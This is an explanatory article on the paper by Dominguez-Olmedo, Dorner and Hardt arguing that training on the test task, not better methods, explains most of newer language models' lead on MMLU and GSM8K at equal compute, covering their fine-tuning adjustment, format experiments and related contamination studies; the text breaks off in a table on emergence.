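# Training on the test task: Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt on why language model benchmark comparisons mislead

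## What training on the test task means

Training on the test task means using knowledge of an evaluation task when training a language model, not necessarily the test questions themselves. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) named the practice in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They argued that it accounts for most of the lead that newer language models hold over older ones on two popular tests, after adjusting for the computation used to train each model. They propose giving every model the same training on the task before comparing scores. The three researchers work at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen and at ETH Zürich. They posted the first version in July 2024 and published a revision under the same title at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025). The institute's notice,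 *Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner, Moritz Hardt* (2025), lists it as an oral presentation.

### Models, compute and tests

Training a language model starts with pretraining. The developer runs an enormous body of text through a neural network and adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. Given a question, it may produce the answer, or it may produce more questions, because questions on the web often come in lists.

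Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller and more specific dataset. Developers usually turn a base model into a chat assistant by fine-tuning it on instruction data, which consists of requests paired with good responses.

Researchers measure the size of a pretraining run by its compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) it took. The usual estimate is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to predict each token and four more to work out how to correct the parameters. Stable LM 2, a small open model that Bellagente, Tow and colleagues describe in *Stable LM 2 1.6B Technical Report* (2024), has 1.6 billion parameters and was trained on about 2 trillion tokens, so its pretraining compute was about 2 × 10²² FLOPs. A small model trained on more data can use about as much compute as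 a larger one. Meta's Llama 2 70B, with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, comes to 8.4 × 10²³ FLOPs, while Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, comes to 7.2 × 10²³. Most of the problems with benchmark comparisons start because the formula ignores what the tokens contain, so a token from a cooking blog counts the same as one from an exam paper.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with known answers, and a model's score is usually its accuracy, the share it gets right. The 2024 paper concentrates on two:

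- MMLU tests knowledge across many subjects with 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with four options. An invented item in its style: "Which organ secretes insulin? A. Liver. B. Pancreas. C. Kidney. D. Spleen." The right response is "B", and blind guessing scores 25%.
- GSM8K tests multistep arithmetic with word problems at school level. An invented item: "A baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 50 rolls. How many rolls are left?" The answer is 22, and guessing scores about zero.

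To answer the MMLU item, a model needs to know the fact about insulin and have the habit of picking one of four listed options and replying with its letter. Someone who has sat a few exams no longer notices the second requirement. A base model has the habit only if it learned it from its training text.

On both benchmarks, models tend to score no better than chance until they reach some scale of compute, after which scores climb sharply. Researchers call this pattern emergence. It has attracted a good deal of attention because an ability that small models show no sign of is hard to predict in large ones.

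### How the shared training set disappeared

For most of the history of machine learning, a benchmark came with a training set and a test set. Everyone trained on the first and reported scores on the second, so nobody had to worry that one model beat another because of differences in training data. ImageNet, the image-recognition benchmark at the centre of the field in the 2010s, worked this way. In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay on the Max Planck Institute's site, Hardt points out that models which ranked well on ImageNet also ranked well on many other datasets, even where the absolute scores did not carry over.

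Researchers followed a version of the same rule with the language models of the 2010s. Pretraining was general, but before comparing models on a benchmark, they fine-tuned each one on the same labelled examples of the task. They made these single-purpose models only to compare the underlying base models.

GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, could attempt a task from a prompt containing a handful of worked examples, with no further training. This method, called few-shot prompting, was much simpler than fine-tuning and became the standard way to test a language model. Around the same time, developers began designing their own training corpora and often kept them private.

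So models no longer shared a training set, or the fine-tuning step that had replaced it. Instead, they were given a prompt with perhaps five examples. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues observe that this is weak preparation compared with the hundreds of thousands of task examples that some newer models are trained on. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues had already argued in 2021 that evaluations should account for the resources used to adapt each model to a task, and Percy Liang and colleagues made a similar case in 2023 for controlling how the adaptation is done.

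### The definition and its revision

The paper's definition widened between versions. In the July 2024 abstract the term covers "techniques to include task-relevant data in the pretraining stage of a language model". The ICLR abstract has "practices that utilize knowledge about evaluation tasks at training time". (The abstract that Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) supplied for the conference's event page keeps the older wording, so both are in circulation.)

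The narrow wording covers only developers who put something into the pretraining corpus, while the wide one covers any training decision guided by knowledge of what the test looks like. The body of the first version already went beyond the abstract. It described using task knowledge at training time and included Google's Gemma, whose developers had chosen their data mixture based on its benchmark results. The revision mostly made the definition match the argument.

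The paper's examples range from obvious to debatable, and Alibaba's Qwen is an obvious one. Bai, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Qwen Technical Report*, state that they put instruction data into pretraining because earlier studies had found that it improves performance on prompted tasks. They also removed every instruction sample that shared 13 consecutive tokens with the test sets they reported on. Such a filter will miss a reworded question, but they clearly wanted the model to practise the tasks and tried to keep it from seeing the test questions.

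OLMo 1.7, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is a similar case, but Ai2 states its motive more frankly. In *OLMo 1.7–7B* (2024), it explains that it had been working to raise a few key metrics, including MMLU. It added Flan, a large collection of existing language datasets rewritten as instructions, to the pretraining corpus. Then, in a final stage of 50 billion tokens, it used all the Flan data it had, along with Wikipedia and mathematical web pages. The MMLU score rose 24 points, to 52. It is unclear how much of the gain came from Flan, because Ai2 also changed the data filtering, training schedule and architecture in the same release, and credits all of these changes.

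Bellagente and colleagues went further with Stable LM 2, restructuring ordinary datasets into fixed formats for tasks such as question answering, summarization and sentiment analysis, and mixing in some instruction data. This data made up only about 1% of the pretraining mix, but that is about 20 billion of 2 trillion tokens. A footnote in their report classes Microsoft's Phi models with the fine-tuned models because of the kind of data used to train them, while granting that they may only have been pretrained. So by early 2024, at least one developer thought that "pretrained" no longer reliably described what a model had been trained on.

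Gemma and Llama 3 are the debatable cases. Their developers chose the proportions of web text, code, books and other data through ablations, training models on different mixtures and comparing their benchmark scores. This can prepare a model for a benchmark without anyone adding exam questions, because the procedure will favour a mixture with more quiz-like text if that text raises the MMLU score. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues say only that models "may" train on the test task implicitly in this way, which seems the right level of confidence. Bellagente and colleagues, who also compared mixtures by benchmark, warn in their appendix that tuning the proportions to downstream tasks risks overfitting to those tasks.

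All of these practices continue. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists reasoning tasks and synthetic data among the model's pretraining data. The Qwen team used extensive ablations on small models to tune the data mixture at the level of individual training samples.

The definition is wide enough to cover almost any developer who looks at a benchmark while building a model, so asking whether a developer trained on the test task is less useful than asking how much. The revision also still defines the practice by what the developer knows, even though a model's score depends on the data it was trained on. An ordinary web crawl contains plenty of quizzes and homework, so a model can train on the task without the developer planning it. The paper treats Llama 2 as having probably trained on some task data because its corpus was mostly web text. Exposure to task data is what matters for comparing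 models, and the developer's knowledge is mainly a reason to expect more of it.

### How it differs from leaked test questions

Data contamination is the presence of a benchmark's own test items in a model's training data. The insulin question shows the difference. If that exact item, with its answer, sits on a web page in the pretraining corpus, the model can score the point from memory, and that is contamination. If the corpus holds ten thousand other four-option questions on medicine, the model has trained on the test task and has still never seen the item. A textbook chapter on the pancreas is neither. (Unless the developer included the chapter because MMLU has medical questions, in which case the wide definition arguably catches it.)

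Contamination and training on the test task need different remedies. Contamination helps a model on particular questions, so a new set should expose it. A model that memorized the old questions will do worse on the new ones. Training on the task also helps with new questions of the same kind, so a new test in the old format would not remove the advantage. Filtering test items out of the training data, as the Qwen team did, does not remove it either.

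Researchers also regard test set contamination and training on the test task differently. Everyone agrees that test items do not belong in training data, and they often get there by accident, through careless web crawling. Training on the test task is often a deliberate choice that developers describe openly in their technical reports. The two can be hard to separate in practice, because many influential instruction datasets contain, or partly derive from, the training sets that accompany benchmarks. Using those training sets is fair by the old rules, but it means that only some models have practiced on material made for the benchmark. The paper's evidence suggests that leaked items are not the main reason newer models do better.

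### Why the authors would not ban it

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues start from the premise that training on the test task is acceptable or, failing that, unavoidable. These are separate claims.

Training on the test task can be defended because predicting the next token is different from answering a question, and much legitimate engineering goes into closing that gap. People want models that answer questions, so it would be strange to forbid developers from training for that. But the strength of this defence depends on the test. Practice at word problems is hard to distinguish from learning to solve them, so a developer who provides it has plausibly built a better model. Training a model to reply with the letter of a multiple-choice option, however, adds nothing to its knowledge of the subject being tested, such as medicine.

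The claim that training on the test task is unavoidable is easier to defend. Every developer has a commercial reason to score well, and a ban would be hard to enforce because outsiders mostly cannot see the training data. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) examined 30 language models and found that only 9 came with enough published information to judge the overlap between training and test data. Data that only resembles the task is harder to check for than test items, because there is no specific text to search for.

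Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt compare training on the test task to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics. The Games were held in Mexico City, at about 2,340 metres, and runners who had trained at altitude in their home countries were better prepared for the thin air. The results caused heated argument. The organizers let everyone train at altitude rather than prohibiting it, and athletes came to regard it as an excellent way to train.

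Altitude training is a good analogy for why prohibition fails, but it fits the remedy less well. Olympic organizers allowed altitude training and left athletes to arrange it themselves. The paper proposes that the evaluator give every model the same training on the task, which is more like sending all the runners to the same mountain camp before the race.

Training on the test task is legitimate, but it can still ruin a comparison. Such preparation is what statisticians call a confounder: it raises scores and differs between models, so a gap in scores might reflect a better model or merely a better-prepared one. Hardt's essay compares this to a weaker student who crammed for an exam and a stronger one who didn't; you can't tell from their marks alone which is which. This may not matter to someone who wants to use a model as released, but it matters to anyone who wants to know whether two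 years of research have produced better ways of turning compute into ability. At equal compute, newer base models lead older ones by about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, and those gaps could come entirely from preparation.

The cleanest way to find out would be to retrain all the models on one common corpus, as researchers did with ImageNet. That would cost far too much, and most developers have not released the data needed to reconstruct their models' training sets. Fine-tuning every model on the same task data costs much less, and the evaluator can do it without knowing anything about the pretraining data.

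## The comparison of newer and older models

To find out whether preparation explains the newer models' lead, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues collected 56 open base models, from Pythia 70M, with 70 million parameters, to Llama 2 70B. They included only models that Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a popular ranking, listed as "pretrained" and whose technical reports didn't mention fine-tuning. The reports also had to give the number of training tokens, which was needed to estimate training compute. The estimates range from about 1.3 × 10²⁰ to 8.4 × 10²³ FLOPs. They ran each model on both tests under the leaderboard's conditions, with five worked examples in the prompt.

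The researchers split the models at November 2023 because around that time technical reports began to mention instruction data and similar material in pretraining. By the dates in their list, 34 models are older and 22 are newer, the latest from June 2024. The date only roughly indicates how much a model was trained on the test task, since some older models may have had a lot of this training and some newer ones little.

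### The gap at equal compute

Newer models have often used more compute as well, so a simple comparison of averages would mix the two influences. The researchers separated them by fitting one equation to all 56 models on each benchmark:

A = α · max(0, log C − c_e) + θN + r + ε

- A is a model's accuracy and C is its pretraining compute.
- r is the accuracy of blind guessing.
- c_e is the point of emergence, on the log scale. Below it the "max" term is zero, so an older model should score no better than chance.
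- α is the slope above that point. Accuracy rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, so every doubling of compute adds the same number of points.
- N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one. (It is not the parameter count here.)
- θ is the recency gap, and ε is random noise.

If an old model and a new one have the same compute, the α term and r are the same for both, so the equation predicts that their scores differ by θ. The fitted θ is 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K, and both are statistically significant. For the significance tests, the researchers treated each model family as one group. This is the cautious choice because models in a family, such as the eight Pythia models, share a developer and a dataset and so aren't independent evidence. The equation accounts for 94% of the variation in MMLU scores and 90% in GSM8K scores.

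The regression gives newer models the same bonus at every scale, but practice might help a mid-sized model more than a large one, so θ is best read as an average. The six smallest models, all Pythias, have no newer counterparts, because every newer model used at least about 7 × 10²¹ FLOPs. They help to locate the point of emergence but provide little information about the gap.

### Fine-tuning every model on the task

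The gap between newer and older models could come from better training methods or just from more training on the test task. The adjustment is meant to distinguish the two, because a gap caused by training on the test task should close once every model has had plenty of it.

For MMLU, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned every model on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions (30 million tokens) from the training sets of other benchmarks. For GSM8K, they used about 600,000 mathematics problems (200 million tokens) from two public collections, MetaMathQA and Orca-Math. Every model went through the data three times. Even the mathematics set, at 600 million tokens over three passes, is 0.03% of the 2 trillion tokens in Llama 2's pretraining. Fine-tuning still requires a lot of computation for an evaluator, since it took about 10,000 hours on H100 processors for all the models, compared with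 about 400 hours for running the tests.

After the fine-tuning, the gap between newer and older models was about half a point on each benchmark and no longer statistically significant. On MMLU, it slightly favoured the older models. The older models had gained far more from the fine-tuning. Many of them had scored at chance level before it and improved by double digits, while most newer models gained little. This is what one would expect if the newer models had already been trained on the test task.

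Models with more compute still did better after heavy fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning did not bring all models to the same score. The equation fitted even more closely than before, accounting for 99% of the variation on MMLU and 96% on GSM8K.

The worry that fine-tuning suited the older models better is harder to dismiss. The first attempts at fine-tuning lowered the accuracy of several newer models, namely Gemma 7B, OLMo 7B, OLMo 1.7 7B, Llama 3 8B and the Qwen 2 models. The researchers reran these with a lower learning rate, the setting that controls how far each training step moves the parameters. To check the whole MMLU result, they then tried five learning rates for each newer model and kept the best one, while the older models kept their original settings. Even with that help, the newer models were only half a point ahead.

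Later work suggests that learning rates are only part of the problem. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned snapshots of the small model OLMo-1B from different stages of pretraining on instruction data. The base model kept improving with more pretraining, but after fine-tuning, the snapshot from 3 trillion tokens followed instructions up to 3% worse than the one from 2.3 trillion and also did worse on standard question-answering tests. They saw this even though they tuned the learning rate for each snapshot. They argue that long pretraining makes a model's parameters more sensitive to any change, so the same fine-tuning destroys more of what the model had learned.

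If this happened among the 56 models, it would have held back the newer ones in particular and could have hidden a real advantage. Seven of the 22 newer models have 2 billion parameters or fewer, and developers trained some of them on extremely large amounts of data, such as 12 trillion tokens for Qwen2 0.5B. But Springer and colleagues found no such decline in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo at up to 3 trillion tokens, and the effect they did find was a few points at most. An effect of that size could plausibly hide a small advantage on MMLU, but probably not one of 19 points on GSM8K.

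The choice of November 2023 as the cutoff matters little. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated the comparison with cutoffs two months earlier and two months later. They also compared models trained mainly on English with models trained on English and Chinese, and ran the original comparison on 36 instruction-tuned and chat models. The table gives the size of each gap in percentage points, whichever group is ahead.

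| Comparison | MMLU, as released | MMLU, adjusted | GSM8K, as released | GSM8K, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base models, split at November 2023 | 7.3 | 0.5 | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Base models, split at September 2023 | 7.4 | 1.4 | 15.8 | 0.5 |
| Base models, split at January 2024 | 5.6 | 1.1 | 14.6 | 0.9 |
| English against English and Chinese | 9.2 | 0.9 | 12.5 | 1.1 |
| Chat models, split at November 2023 | 6.3 | 0.1 | 15.4 | 2.7 |

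The language split is the most informative of these. It only partly overlaps with the date split, because Baichuan, InternLM and Skywork are older models with Chinese data, while Gemma and Llama 3 are newer models trained mainly on English. The models with Chinese data lead by a wide margin as released, and that lead also disappears after fine-tuning. So release date is only one of several ways to pick out a group of models that happened to be better prepared for the benchmarks.

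The gap between newer and older chat models is a little surprising, since their developers had already fine-tuned them on instructions. The researchers suggest that developers in early and mid-2023 tuned chat models to please human judges, and only later aimed at benchmark scores. The largest remaining gap in the table is 2.7 points on GSM8K, so the researchers' word for the chat results, "equalizes", slightly overstates the result on that benchmark.

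### Recreating the gap with older models

The adjustment removes the gap, but that alone does not show that training on the test task can create a gap of this size. To test this, the researchers kept one copy of each older model unchanged and fine-tuned another on the task data for a single pass. They fine-tuned only models with at least 7 × 10²¹ FLOPs, to match the range of the newer models. Both copies had the same pretraining, so any difference between them must come from the fine-tuning.

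The copies trained on the test task outscored the other copies by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' leads of 7.3 and 19.1 over the older ones. The larger gap makes sense because some of the newer models may not have trained on the task. When the researchers applied the adjustment to both sets of copies, the difference fell to 0.6 points on each benchmark.

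Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt also tested whether older models that had trained on the test task could still be told apart from newer ones. They trained a classifier to predict whether a model was old or new from its compute and score. With the older models as released, the classifier was right 64.6% of the time on MMLU and 73.9% on GSM8K, where chance is 50%. After the older models had trained on 64,000 task examples, its accuracy fell to 52.2% and 52.5%. This is supporting evidence at best, because the classifier had only two numbers for each of 56 models and, at least on MMLU, was not very accurate even before the extra training.

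The reconstruction is the best evidence in the study, because the researchers knew the cause of the gap and the adjustment removed it. They did not run the opposite test, with models known to have better pretraining at equal compute, to check that the adjustment preserves a real lead. The advantage of greater compute does survive the adjustment, which is reassuring, but it would be more reassuring to see the same for an advantage in, say, architecture.

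### The causal reading

In an appendix, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues turn this into a causal claim. A model's recency N can affect its accuracy A in several ways. Newer models may have more compute C and more training on the test task T. Compute can itself increase T, since a bigger corpus is likely to contain more exam-like text. Recency may also affect accuracy directly, through anything else developers have learned to do better. The question is how much of the gap comes through T and how much is direct.

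Nobody can observe T. But fine-tuning can change it, and the researchers treat the adjustment as an intervention that sets T to the same value t for every model. They write accuracy before fine-tuning as

A = f(C) + ψN + γT + η + ε

where f(C) is the contribution of compute, ψ is the direct effect of recency, γ is the value of task training and η is a constant. After fine-tuning, γT becomes γt, which is the same for everybody. Any gap that remains at equal compute is therefore ψ. Subtracting the second score from the first cancels f(C) and ψN and leaves γ(T − t), plus noise. If that difference still depends on recency, newer models must have had more task training to begin with. Put simply, the indirect effect is how much less the newer models gained from fine-tuning.

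The indirect effect is 7.1 points on MMLU (standard error 1.8) and 16.8 on GSM8K (standard error 3.2). The direct effect is −0.4 points on MMLU (standard error 0.9) and 0.0 on GSM8K (standard error 3.2). The researchers found no evidence that the newer models' improvements come from anything except training on the test task.

"No evidence of an effect" is accurate for both benchmarks, but the estimate is much less precise on GSM8K than on MMLU. A rough 95% interval, two standard errors either side of the estimate, runs from about −2 to +1.5 points on MMLU, so any direct advantage of newer models there is small. On GSM8K it runs from about −6 to +6 points, so the data do not exclude a direct advantage of 6 points, about a third of the original gap. It seems safe to say that task training explains most of the GSM8K gap, but not that it explains all of it.

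The causal reading also depends on assumptions, mainly saturation. Newer models start with more task training, so giving every model the same extra amount makes them equal only if further practice eventually stops helping. The researchers' evidence for saturation is that the older models caught up, which is somewhat circular because saturation is needed to interpret the catching up. But if saturation failed, the result would be worse for the newer models. They would have kept some of their head start in practice after the adjustment and still only tied with the older models, so the direct effect would be negative.

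Two other assumptions seem more fragile. The first is that fine-tuning after pretraining has the same effect as mixing task data into pretraining. The classifier's failure to tell the two apart modestly supports this. The second is that training on the task helps every model equally, since γ does not depend on recency. If models pretrained for longer respond worse to fine-tuning, as Springer and colleagues found for OLMo-1B, then γ differs between the groups and the split into direct and indirect effects is inaccurate.

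In practice, T includes whatever the older models learned from the fine-tuning data. For MMLU, that is probably mostly the habit of answering multiple-choice questions, since 30 million tokens are too few to teach much medicine or law. But working through 600,000 mathematics problems must teach a model some mathematics. If a developer had improved pretraining by adding good mathematical text, the benefit would count here as task training. The GSM8K result is still interesting because it shows that older models could gain the newer models' advantage with little extra training, but it does not show that the advantage was superficial.

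### What remains of the progress

Adjustment changes how good the models look. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare three families that probably had very different amounts of training on the test task. Pythia's training data was the Pile, a curated collection unlikely to contain much task data, whereas Llama 2's included web text and Qwen 1.5's included instruction data. Before adjustment, Qwen 1.5 outperforms the other two at any given level of compute, and every Pythia model scores at chance, so making Pythia larger appears not to help. After adjustment, the three families' scores follow very similar curves as compute increases. The original scores would mislead someone choosing a base model to fine-tune.

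Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report that rankings also shift, with the average model moving 7.7 places out of 56 on GSM8K and one moving 21. On MMLU the average was 4.8 places and the maximum 16. They also conclude that, because people often judge a pretraining dataset by the benchmark scores of models trained on it, a "high-quality" dataset may simply contain more of the test task. The winning dataset in DataComp-LM, a competition to build the best pretraining corpus, came from a filter that used a popular fine-tuning dataset as its example of good text.

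To measure overall progress, the researchers drew the Pareto frontier, which shows the best accuracy any model had reached with a given amount of compute or less. They drew it once for the older models and once for all 56, then measured the area between the two lines. For the models as released, the area is 0.18 on MMLU and 0.42 on GSM8K. After the adjustment, it is 0.03 and 0.08. They describe this as a sixfold reduction, though the reduction on GSM8K is closer to fivefold. Adding models to a frontier can raise it but never lower it, so some of the small remaining area could be due to chance.

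Developers may still have made progress between 2023 and mid-2024 that this comparison misses, because it holds pretraining compute fixed, and compute is only one of the resources a model requires. Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, and Llama 2 70B, with 70 billion, took similar amounts of compute to pretrain. Meta reports MMLU scores of 66.6% and 69.7% for the two base models as released, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues likewise find that they perform about equally well, so a chart of accuracy against compute shows hardly any progress.

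But the newer model is almost nine times smaller. At roughly two operations per parameter per token, it needs about 16 billion operations to produce a token, while the older one needs 140 billion. Storing its parameters at two bytes each takes 16 gigabytes of memory instead of 140, so it fits on one good graphics card, while the older one needs a small server. Fine-tuning it also takes proportionally less compute.

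According to the Chinchilla scaling laws, which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, training compute is best used at around 20 tokens per parameter. Meta trained Llama 2 70B on about 29 tokens per parameter and Llama 3 8B on nearly 1,900. By that rule, it used the compute for Llama 3 8B very inefficiently, and the smaller model should have been clearly worse. Perhaps Meta's methods had improved enough to make up the difference, or perhaps training a small model for so long is less inefficient than the laws imply. The recency gap doesn't show which explanation is right, because θ compares models at equal compute regardless of their size.

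## Question format, leaked test items and emergent abilities

Practice could have taught the newer models more of the facts that MMLU covers, the answers to leaked test items, or just how to answer multiple-choice questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried to distinguish these possibilities by giving the models the same questions in two formats.

### Cloze and multiple choice

The question about which organ secretes insulin can be scored as multiple choice or as cloze. In multiple-choice scoring, the evaluator shows the model the question with all four lettered options and checks which letter the model rates as the most probable next token. In cloze scoring, the evaluator shows only the question and calculates how probable the model rates "Liver", "Pancreas", "Kidney" and "Spleen" as continuations. The most probable one counts as the answer. Cloze scoring is close to what a model does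 in pretraining. Multiple choice also requires matching an answer to its letter, which smaller models do poorly, with a strong tendency to pick "A".

Hugging Face's leaderboard used multiple choice for MMLU but cloze scoring for ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, which also have four options per question. ARC Challenge consists of grade-school questions, and HellaSwag tests common sense by having the model pick how an everyday scene continues. With cloze scoring, newer models led older ones at equal compute by 0.1 points on ARC and 1.2 on HellaSwag, and neither gap was statistically significant. When the researchers rewrote both benchmarks in MMLU's format, the gaps grew to 12.0 and 11.4 points. When they switched MMLU to cloze scoring, its gap shrank from about 7 points to 0.8.

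Fine-tuning every model on the multiple-choice practice set for MMLU reduced the gaps on the rewritten ARC and HellaSwag to 1.4 and 0.9 points. So the practice questions don't have to resemble the test questions closely, as long as the kind of task is the same.

A model that knows more about the pancreas should do better in both formats, and so should one that has memorized the test item, because memorization would make "Pancreas" a more probable continuation. Skill with lettered questions helps only with multiple choice, the format in which the newer models lead. Leaked items could produce the same pattern if models had memorized the answer letters but not the words, but this is less plausible for HellaSwag, whose standard version has no letters.

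Cloze scoring is also an imperfect measure of knowledge. A correct answer can be improbable just because it is long or oddly worded, and a question like "Which of these is not a mammal?" needs its options to make sense. The best models also score only about 50% on MMLU this way, compared with about 70% with multiple choice, which leaves less room for a gap between newer and older models. But that gap shrinks by almost nine-tenths, while the range of scores shrinks by only roughly half. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that newer models do not necessarily "know more", and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

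More recent work supports treating the format as a separate skill. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked when, during training, a model became able to retrieve facts through different question formats. It became competent at completing sentences after 70,000 training steps, at multiple choice after 99,000, and at a negated form of multiple choice after 868,000. Although the model learned completion first, only 32% of the facts it could already retrieve in some other format became retrievable through completion by the expected step, compared with 72% for multiple choice. A wrong completion is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the fact.

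### Benchmarks chosen to avoid leaks

In June 2024 Hugging Face replaced the benchmarks on its leaderboard, partly because its staff suspected that some models were contaminated, meaning that they had trained on benchmark items or "on data very similar to benchmark data". The quoted phrase also covers training on the test task. The staff considered three of the new benchmarks uncontaminated so far: GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with restricted access, and MuSR and MMLU Pro, which were very recent. MuSR tests multistep reasoning about short stories, and MMLU Pro is a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question.

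Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested their 56 models on these three and two more: BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark. For the adjusted scores they reused the models they had already fine-tuned, so nobody had tailored the fine-tuning data to the new tests. The table gives the newer models' lead in percentage points.

| Benchmark | As released | Adjusted | Adjusted gap significant? |
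|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 | No |
| MuSR | 1.5 | 0.0 | No |
| BBH | 2.5 | 1.5 | No |
| MMLU Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 | Yes |
| MMLU Pro, cut to four options | 4.9 | 1.6 | No |
| MATH Level 5 | 1.6 | 1.3 | Yes |

The gaps are small partly because these tests are hard and even the best models did poorly. The gap on GPQA is 14.5% of the difference between the best and worst models' scores, close to MMLU's 15.3%.

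GPQA and MuSR provide the best evidence that leaked test items don't explain newer models' lead. Newer models score higher on both, although their developers are unlikely to have had the test items, and training on unrelated multiple-choice questions removes the lead. But the near-zero gap after this training is weaker evidence than it appears, because GPQA scores range only from about 25%, which is chance, to about 35%, so there was little lead to remove.

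On MMLU Pro and MATH Level 5, most of the lead remains after the adjustment. The researchers suspect that their practice data did not match these tests closely enough. MATH Level 5 contains far more formulas in LaTeX, a typesetting language, than their mathematics data. Their multiple-choice data mostly has four options, so it rarely trained the models to answer with the letters after "D" that MMLU Pro also uses. To check this, they randomly removed six wrong options from every MMLU Pro question. The gap between the released models grew to 4.9 points, but the adjustment cut it to 1.6. This fits their explanation, although a gap remained that was not statistically significant.

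They ran no such check on MATH Level 5, where the adjustment removed only about a fifth of the gap. The theory risks becoming impossible to refute if every gap that closes is attributed to newer models having practised more and every gap that remains is attributed to practice data that wasn't relevant enough. Newer models may simply be somewhat better at hard mathematics.

### Reworded test questions

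So far, a leaked item has been assumed to help a model only with that item. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, give a reason to doubt this. They study soft contamination, which is training on semantic duplicates of test items. A semantic duplicate poses the same problem as a test item in different words, so learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. For example, two programming exercises might both require a function that flattens a nested list.

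They searched a 1% sample of the pretraining data for Olmo 3, an open model from Ai2, and all the data from its later training stages, about 260 gigabytes altogether. For each test item, they retrieved the most similar training texts, and a language model judged whether these were duplicates. They found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and for 76% of the problems in a benchmark from Codeforces, a competitive programming site. Filters that look for matching strings, like the 13-token filter the Qwen team used, miss nearly all of these duplicates. The best single filter removed 6.5% of those for Codeforces and 0.3% of those for MBPP.

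To measure the effect, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the items in a benchmark and tested it on both halves. On MuSR, accuracy on the half without duplicates rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, about the same as on the duplicated half. Accuracy on a separate set of detective stories stayed flat, but Olmo 3 scores near chance on those, so that test was unlikely to reveal an improvement. Reworded duplicates added only 7 points on the unseen half of MBPP and nothing on the unseen half of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles.

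In a more realistic test, the researchers mixed 500 reworded MuSR items into a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples, four for each item in one half of the benchmark. They had estimated this rate from MBPP, because they found no duplicates of MuSR in the Olmo 3 data they searched. Three models, Olmo 3 and two from the Qwen family, ended up 10 to 11 points ahead on the unseen half, compared with copies trained on clean data. (For Olmo 3, part of the difference arose because the clean copy got worse as training went on.)

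These results weaken the inference from GPQA and MuSR. Access gates and recent publication dates keep copies of the test items out of the training data, but someone else may have written the same problem in different words. If training on duplicates of some items also improves performance on the rest, new questions of the same kind might not reveal the leak.

The format result holds up better, because training on a reworded MMLU question would teach a model the fact as well as the format. That should raise cloze scores too, and newer models barely lead on those. The same check is not possible for GSM8K, because its questions have no answer options to remove. Hugging Face's staff said GSM8K had ended up in some instruction datasets, so reworded or even exact items could plausibly explain part of the 19-point gap on that benchmark. This does not show that the 56 models were contaminated in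 this way, since Spiesberger and colleagues examined a later generation of models.

Whether the gain on unseen MuSR items should count as contamination is also debatable. The reworded items from the other half are practice questions of the same kind, and each came with a worked solution from Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model. As a control, the researchers trained Olmo 3 on the texts in its corpus that most resembled MuSR items without being duplicates, and its score barely changed. But they had found nothing like MuSR in that corpus, so the control does not show what practice on new MuSR-style problems would have done. Most of the MuSR gain could come from training on the test task rather than from contamination.

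Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, made the missing comparison on GPT-2 Large, a much smaller model from 2019. They continued its pretraining on either the test items or an equal number of other items from the same dataset, then fine-tuned both copies on the training set. In summarization, the two copies mostly performed about equally well, and across their experiments, the other items often helped as much as the test items. Bigger models probably memorize more, so the result may not carry over to them. Still, it suggests that much of the apparent benefit of leaked test items can come from practice on the task.

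### Where emergence begins

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) includes MMLU and GSM8K among its examples of emergence, in which scores jump from chance level at some scale of compute. But if an MMLU score depends heavily on handling lettered questions, the jump may mostly mark the scale at which models pick up that skill from ordinary pretraining text. A small model might have some of the knowledge but still score near chance because it can't handle the format.

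Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested this on the older models, which presumably had less practice. They evaluated each model at several points during fine-tuning and refitted their regression to find the point of emergence, c_e. They also fitted a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of compute, with no flat stretch at the start. The R² in the table is the share of the variation in accuracy that this line accounts for.

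| Benchmark | Task examples | Point of emergence (FLOPs) | R² of straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | 0.63 |
| MMLU | 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 0.80 |
| MMLU | 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 0.91 |
| MMLU | 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 0.95 |
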